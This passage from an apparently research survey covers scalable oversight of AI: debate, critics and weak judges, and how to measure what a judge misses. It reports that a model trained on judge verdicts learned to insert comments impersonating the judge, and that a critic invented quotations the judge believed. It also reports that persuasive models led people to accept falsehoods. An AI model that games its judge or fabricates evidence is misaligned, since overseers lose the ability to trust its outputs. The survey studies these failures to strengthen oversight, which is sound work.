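| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two differences are too small to distinguish from zero, and the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the unassisted judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic was not clearly better at this, and the judge often just summarised the critic's objection. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

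*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal), a shorter account of the same experiment, describes a program that had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes added up to s. The program rejected a request only if s was less than n, though the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge traced the sample inputs and accepted the program. With a critic, the judge learned of the lower bound, tried n = 3 and s = 3, saw that the total could not be less than 5, and rejected the program.

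In a failed case, the critic correctly objected that another program gave the wrong output for n = 0. In a table of checks, the judge attributed to the program a special rule for zero that was not in the code, and accepted the program with high confidence. The critic had supplied the relevant fact and the judge could see the code, so more disclosure would not have prevented the judge's error.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the three pairs that benefited, the judge reached the same verdict in 94–99% of cases when the experimenters removed all later speeches. The rate at which the judge accepted wrong solutions also fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, without the judge rejecting many more right ones. This matters if the labels are used as rewards, because accepting a wrong solution teaches a model to produce more like it.

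### Letting the experts settle their disagreement

Perhaps a weak judge should not have to decide between expert arguments. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used difficult multiple-choice questions on which two strong models had initially given different answers, one of them right. The models looked for the exact point on which they disagreed, and each could adopt the other's answer. The judge then read the exchange and chose an answer.

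| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate between fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Two experts advising separately | 57.0% |
| Collaborative disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always taking the stronger expert's original answer | 64.6% |

Debate looks like a large improvement over the judge alone, but much of this comes from narrowing several options to two. A judge who tossed a coin between the experts' answers would have scored 50%. Collaboration did better than debate in 10 of 12 combinations of judge, experts and question set, though on average it fell slightly short of always trusting the stronger expert. (A judge may not know which expert that is.)

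The collaborating experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases. When they agreed, GPT-4o-mini accepted their answer 605 times out of 607, so most of the remaining errors must have come from the experts agreeing on a false answer. The judge's assisted belief had become the experts' belief. This helps her when they are honest and well informed but gives her little protection otherwise. Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts generally follow their instructions and reason reliably. With judges stronger than the two in the table, debate did slightly better than collaboration.

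### Training on the judge's verdicts

The experiments so far used models that had not been trained to persuade their judge. Rewarding a model according to a judge's verdicts gives it an incentive to find the judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) measured this on mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether each answer was correct. The reward was the share of votes in favour.

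Without a critic, the model learned to add comments that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic, whose reward was the share of votes against the solution. The model did not learn to impersonate the judge, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before, and accuracy held near its peak.

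Peak accuracy was 72.6% without the critic and 74.7% with it. Training directly on the answer key gave 77.3%, so debate recovered 45% of the difference between training on the unassisted judge and training on the key. The formula is the same as for the reading experiments, but here it uses the trained model's accuracy, and the ceiling comes from an answer key instead of an informed judge.

The result also depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long texts. A limit prevents this but may leave too little room to explain a subtle error.

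Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. The critic began inventing quotations, and the judge often believed them. When the first player could answer the critic, the judge was more reliable and the trained model was almost as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge. Later speeches may therefore be useful during training, even though they made no difference to the verdicts in Elasky and colleagues' study.

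A further test used the answer key to train the critic in two ways. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when rewarded for that, but it improved slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The stronger model could find the truth but had trouble persuading the judge of it, even when rewarded for doing so.

### How judges revise their beliefs

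Most judges of the reading debates began with no opinion, but in practice an overseer often has one and may also know which answer the AI system prefers. Recchia and colleagues studied people in this position. They told 192 participants that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always; it was right on 75% of the questions the researchers chose. Participants gave probabilities before and after talking to GPT-4, and half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading both sides didn't help overall, but it improved accuracy on questions that GPT-4 had got wrong.

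In the second study, participants researched GPT-4's answers online, and one group also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong. If people weigh evidence correctly, more of it should on average lower their confidence in a wrong answer. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs, would explain the opposite result.

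Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people working with a language model had outperformed both unassisted people and the model alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were correct less often. Successful participants may simply have relied on their own answer when they knew it and deferred to the model when they didn't, a strategy that stops helping once the model knows everything the person does.

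A single persuasive AI system poses the same danger more directly. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports conversations in which language models argued for true or false positions. Falsehoods were as persuasive as truths to people who had little confidence in their initial answer. They were relatively less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the truth. Few people were, since only 21% of initial answers were held with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong.

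Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether an opponent can correct such beliefs. They wrote pairs of true and false statements on ten unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, and chose judges so that about half held a mistaken general view of their topic. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for the two statements. The five experiments with human judges had 507 participants in total.

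The share of human judges who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% afterwards. Consultancy brought no improvement (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The change after debate is statistically significant, but it took the judges from below chance (50%) to modestly above it. When the experimenters asked about a related claim instead of the one debated, 58.4% chose correctly, which was not reliably better than chance. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

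Language models gave mixed results as judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79% (a change that could be due to chance), and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. In other trials, prompts gave the models a true or false general belief before the debate. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 91% to 93% with a true belief and from 13% to 8% with a false one, so the same debates moved it further toward its starting belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected some of its errors when given a false belief, rising from 4% to 20%. Carro and colleagues caution that the prompts told the models both to answer from an assigned perspective and to change their minds for good reasons, so some of this may reflect conflicting instructions.

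They suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The human judges knew little about the topics, while the larger models had probably been trained on the relevant facts and started with high accuracy. This would fit the strong results with hidden stories and the weaker ones when the judge sees everything. It does not explain why Gemma-3-4B did so much worse, which looks more like a failure to evaluate the arguments.

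Adding more judges did not reliably help the language models. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority who held the true view gave it up 16.5% of the time during discussion, while those who held the false view gave it up 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models and assigned personalities, the rates were 11.1% and 27.8%. Discussion raised the mixed panels' accuracy from 58% to 64% but did not improve the accuracy of the panels of identical judges.

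## How to measure the gap

To measure the gap, a researcher needs an unaided belief, an assisted belief and a full-information posterior for the same claim from the same kind of judge. The full-information posterior is the hardest to get, and it is the reference against which the researcher compares the other two.

### Building the reference

When the evidence fits in a document, the judge can read it, as the language models did in Kenton and colleagues' study. Each fresh copy of a model starts with no record of earlier sessions, so the same model can supply all three beliefs in any order. A person can't forget the document, so she has to give her informed belief last, and by then the debate may have affected how she reads it. Researchers can instead give the debate and the document to different people, but then some of the measured gap may come from differences in their priors.

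Kenton and colleagues describe their design as a simplified form of "sandwiching", in which a less expert group uses a model to try to match a more expert group. They replaced the expert group with an answer key. A study of the gap would have to include the experts and ask them for probabilities.

If the evidence is scattered, the reference can be someone who investigates the claim for a fixed number of hours. Researchers can give her twice as long on a random sample of claims to see whether the extra time changes her beliefs.

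Researchers can also use a panel of experts, but the experts may disagree, as *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns. If half the panel ends at 0.95 and half at 0.25, the average is 0.60. A scheme that left the security officer at 0.60 would seem to have no gap, although she would agree with nobody on the panel. Reporting her distance from each group is safer.

### Noise in the reference

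Two careful readings of the same document can produce different probabilities, and this noise inflates the measured squared gap. Suppose readings scatter around 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the assisted belief is 0.62. The true squared gap is 0.23², or 0.053, but comparing the assisted belief with a single reading gives 0.063 on average. Averaging n independent readings divides the excess by n. With only two readings, a researcher can multiply the assisted belief's difference from the first reading by its difference from the second. This product averages 0.053 because independent errors cancel on average.

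Language-model judges are easy to run repeatedly. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), models judged each question 50 times. Their verdicts flipped 14% of the time on average, and 56% of the time on the worst question. Taking the majority verdict of 11 runs cut the expected number of wrong outcomes per 100 comparisons from about 14 to about 5.

Re-running one judge reveals only part of the noise. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) re-ran several judges ten times to see whether they reproduced 15 expected rankings of one model above another. Twelve rankings held up under the main judge, but only eight under every judge.

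A researcher should also vary how they present the material to the judge. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), five models judged each item with the answers in both orders and with three sets of instructions, which gave 30 judgements per item. With a long source, the researcher can also shuffle the documents. The spread of the results shows the range of verdicts a judge might reach from the same evidence. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) recommends balancing the sequence of calls, so that nobody mistakes a drift over time for an effect of order. It also treats any change to the instructions or software as creating a new judge.

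### An early dataset of slow judgements

Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, collected about 25,000 judgements from more than 800 people, who gave a quick probability and then revised it twice. In one task, people judged comparisons, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, without looking anything up. They had 15 seconds, then another minute, then another three minutes. In the other task, they used a search engine to judge statements by US politicians and journalists, with periods of 30, 90 and 360 seconds.

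Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* aimed to train programs on many fast judgements and a few slow ones, and then predict slow judgements that the programs had not seen. It compares this to the step in amplification where a model learns to predict the judgements of a person with help. The best program had a mean squared error of 0.098 on the comparisons, while guessing 50% every time gave 0.138. On the political statements, the figures were 0.123 and 0.137.

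Evans and colleagues concluded that the dataset had serious flaws. Slow judgements were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than the researchers had hoped. Differences between people were hard to distinguish from noise, and there were too few questions for a program to learn which questions people find hard. They recommended tasks that need more research, more judgements per person, and answers that carry more information than the probability of a yes. A few minutes of thought is also a poor substitute for full information when measuring the gap.

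### Choosing a distance

Suppose the claim is that an update is sound, and it is. The officer gives this a probability of 0.40 unaided and 0.62 after a debate, and would give it 0.85 after reading everything. The share recovered, which the reading experiments calculated from accuracy, depends on the measure:

| Measure | Unaided | Assisted | Full information | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
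| Probability | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 49% |
| Log-odds | −0.41 | 0.49 | 1.73 | 42% |
| Log loss | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 58% |

On a probability scale, a move from 0.50 to 0.60 counts the same as one from 0.89 to 0.99, although the second takes more evidence. On a log-odds scale, equal amounts of evidence count equally, so log-odds suit a researcher who wants to know how much of the evidence a scheme passed on. The share is lower in log-odds than in probability because moving from 0.62 to 0.85 takes more evidence than moving from 0.40 to 0.62.

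Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to the right answer. It gives the most credit for moving away from a confident mistake. Unlike the other two measures, it requires the researcher to know whether the claim is true. To remove that dependence, one can average the extra loss over both outcomes, using the full-information posterior r as the probability that the claim is true:

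$$D(q) = r\ln\frac{r}{q} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-r}{1-q}.$$

This is how much worse a fully informed judge would expect the belief q to score than her own. It falls from 0.43 when q is 0.40 to 0.13 when q is 0.62, so the share recovered is 70%. The same three beliefs can give shares from 42% to 70% depending on the measure, so researchers should choose the measure before they see the results. They should also add up the distances across claims before dividing. If the officer starts at 0.84 and a debate moves her to 0.80, her share for that claim, measured in probability, is −400%, which would dominate an average across claims.

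None of these figures shows whether the debate changed her decision. With her usual points, she installs an update when her probability that it is sound is above two thirds. She would hold this one back at both 0.40 and 0.62, but at 0.85 she would install it and expect to gain 0.55 points. The debate has therefore recovered none of the lost decision value. If she lost only 1 point for installing a flawed update, instead of 2, her threshold would be one half and the debate would have recovered all of the lost value.

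The remaining gap leads her to a worse decision only if her threshold lies between 0.62 and 0.85. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of reasoning to explain what common scores measure. Accuracy assumes a threshold of one half. The Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, weights decision losses equally at every threshold, while log loss gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) cites a theorem by Mark Schervish that extends this to all sufficiently regular proper scoring rules, each with its own weights on the thresholds.

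Flores and colleagues also propose averaging over only the plausible thresholds. If the officer's threshold could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.7, with equal weight throughout, the debate recovered 24% of the lost value. Decision value is the better measure when researchers know roughly what decision the judge faces and what each mistake costs. If many people will use her probability for different purposes, a distance between probabilities is safer. (The shortfall that Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh define is a lost decision value relative to K, after subtracting the price of messages.)

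In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied decision value to the detection of faked videos. They estimated how well an ideal decision-maker could do with only people's verdicts, only an AI system's predictions, or only the verdicts of people who had seen those predictions. The AI's predictions provided about 65% of the available value and unaided people's verdicts about 15%. The verdicts of people who had seen the predictions provided about 30%, which means they left out much of the predictions' value.

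Full information here meant seven features researchers had labelled in each video, along with the human and AI judgements. The ideal decision-maker also learned from labelled cases how much weight to give each. The benchmark therefore shows what someone could have achieved with this information, which may be far from what the participants would have concluded from it.

### When the informed judge is wrong

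Now suppose the update is flawed and the officer's three beliefs are the same as before. The debate has still reduced the gap from 0.45 to 0.23, but it has moved her away from the truth.

| | Unaided (0.40) | Assisted (0.62) | Full information (0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in probability | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Log loss if the update is sound | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Log loss if the update is flawed | 0.51 | 0.97 | 1.90 |
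| Verdict if the update is flawed | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

An accuracy score would fall as the scheme approached its target. The share recovered, calculated from log loss, would also be misleading. It comes to 33% because the debate and full information both make log loss worse, so the minus signs cancel.

Scoring beliefs against the true answers can still measure the gap over many claims if the informed judge is calibrated, meaning that 85% of the claims to which she would give 0.85 are true. For claims like this one, the average log loss would then be 0.86 unaided, 0.55 assisted and 0.42 with full information. The assisted loss exceeds the full-information loss by 0.13, which equals D(0.62). But if fewer than about 65% of such claims are true, a scheme that closed the gap completely would have a higher average log loss than no scheme. A researcher with an answer key should therefore report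 the full-information posterior's score against the key separately from each belief's distance to that posterior.

The data from Evans and colleagues show how different the two targets can be. Predicting that everyone would give the right answer with certainty produced a mean squared error of 0.216 on the comparisons and 0.242 on the political statements, which is worse than predicting 50% every time. Predicting the average response to true claims and the average response to false ones reduced the error to about 0.11 on both tasks.

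### Whether honesty pays

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) raise another objection to using judge accuracy as the measure. They imagine a scheme in which an AI system chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on a sample of school mathematics problems, it chose the right one more than 90% of the time. The judge would therefore look very accurate, although the scheme involves no oversight.

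They propose measuring the incentive to be honest, with a quantity they call the agent score difference:

$$\text{ASD} = \ln p_\top - \ln p_\bot.$$

Here p_⊤ is the judge's probability for the true answer after an AI system has argued for it, and p_⊥ is her probability for the false answer after the system has argued for that one. These come from separate runs, so they need not add up to 1. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference log p_⊤ − log p_⊥ is 0.29, and honesty is rewarded slightly more. A judge who always believes the system gives 1 in both runs, so the difference is 0. When two identical debaters speak simultaneously, both runs have the same transcript, and the difference is the judge's log-odds for the true answer.

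Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested several schemes on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They used a Brier-score version of the measure, which runs from −2 to 2.

| Scheme | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument for one side | 1.23 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |

Debate gave the strongest incentive for honesty, though it was only modestly stronger than the incentive from rewarding agreement with the unaided judge. The incentive grew as the debaters became more persuasive, but showed no clear trend in consultancy. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suspect that questioning the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate.

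The AI systems argued for false answers because their prompts told them to, so the results apply to systems that deceive without being told to only if those systems behave similarly. The results are also averages, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst cases too, since a single undetected lie could be catastrophic.

The agent score difference, like the comparison of reward labels by Elasky and colleagues, bears on what a model would learn from the judge's verdicts. It does not measure the gap, because its formula leaves out the judge's full-information posterior. If one scheme gives p_⊤ = 0.8 and p_⊥ = 0.4, and another gives 0.4 and 0.2, both have a difference of 0.69. But if the officer would assign the true answer a probability of 0.85 after reading everything, honest argument leaves her 0.05 short under the first scheme and 0.45 short under the second.

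A scheme can have no gap and still have a negative score. If the judge would give the true answer a probability of only 0.3 after seeing all the evidence, a scheme that always brought her to 0.3 would score ln 0.3 − ln 0.7, or about −0.85. Lying would score higher than honesty because it would agree with her informed but mistaken view.

### When nobody can read everything

For the questions that most need oversight, there may be more evidence than any judge can take in. A researcher can instead measure the gap with 10 pages of evidence, then 100, then 1,000, and extrapolate to the full set. This works only if the trend continues. In the example with three clues to sabotage, the officer's probability of a flaw is 0.10 before she sees any clue, still 0.10 after one, then 0.36 after two and 0.74 after all three. Someone who stopped after the first clue would have concluded that more evidence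 made no difference.

Researchers can also check whether the scheme's result is stable by adding more rounds, reversing the speaking order, or bringing in new AI systems and rewarding them for finding an argument that changes the judge's mind. A large change shows that the first result was not final, but stability is weaker evidence, because a stable result can still differ from the judge's full-information posterior. In the debate over eight facts, the judge's probability was 0.62 after one round and again after three, but it would have been 0.88 if she had seen all the facts. Reversing the order would not have exposed that gap either, as the last-mover result showed. New AI systems may share the old ones' blind spots or lack the same facts.

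Kenton and colleagues found that average accuracy did not change significantly when they cut debates from three rounds to one, had debaters speak in turn instead of simultaneously, or ran each debate with the answers in both orders. But judges did better when they could read the hidden articles.

A belief can also settle without any new evidence. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) treats a language model's "final" belief as the limit its probabilities approach as it keeps conditioning on its own earlier answers. This limit may be far from what the model would conclude after reading a document it has never seen.

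Other checks use the rule that a Bayesian cannot predict the direction of her next change of mind. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) fits a line that predicts the change in belief from the starting belief. A slope of 0.1 means that a judge whose starting belief is 0.5 higher tends to rise by 0.05 more. Bayesian updating gives a slope of zero on average, and a positive slope suggests that the judge is moving further in the direction she already leaned.

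When single models reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. In debates between copies of a model, none of the 18 slopes for forecasting questions was clearly different from zero, but 11 of 18 were clearly positive when the models had to decide whether a conference should accept a research paper. Steeper slopes were associated with worse forecasts, but He and colleagues found no such link for the paper decisions, perhaps because acceptance is a noisy standard.

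Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, compare how much a belief moves with how much uncertainty it removes. If π₀ to π_T are someone's successive probabilities for a claim, Bayesian updating implies that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(\pi_{t+1}-\pi_t)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi_0(1-\pi_0)-\pi_T(1-\pi_T)\right].$$

This test would flag the judge in feature debate whose belief went from 0.09 to 0.92, then to 0.07, then to 0.93 as debaters revealed sign errors. Her beliefs moved by about 2.1 in total on this measure, while a Bayesian with her prior would move by at most 0.08 on average, and would move as much as she did less than 4% of the time. Augenblick and Rabin also applied the test to more than 3,000 people forecasting geopolitical events, and found that their beliefs moved about 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty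 justified.

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies both tests to AI agents and warns that noise in the belief estimates biases the results. A random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each estimate adds 0.02 to the measured movement at every step. Errors in the starting belief also lower the slope, which can hide a drift towards the judge's existing view.

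Some faulty updating passes even without noise. Augenblick and Rabin point out that a judge who always went from 0.5 to 0.75 would pass their test, though no Bayesian could expect to do that. An officer who ignored every argument and stayed at her prior would pass both tests, but her gap would be as large as before the scheme began.
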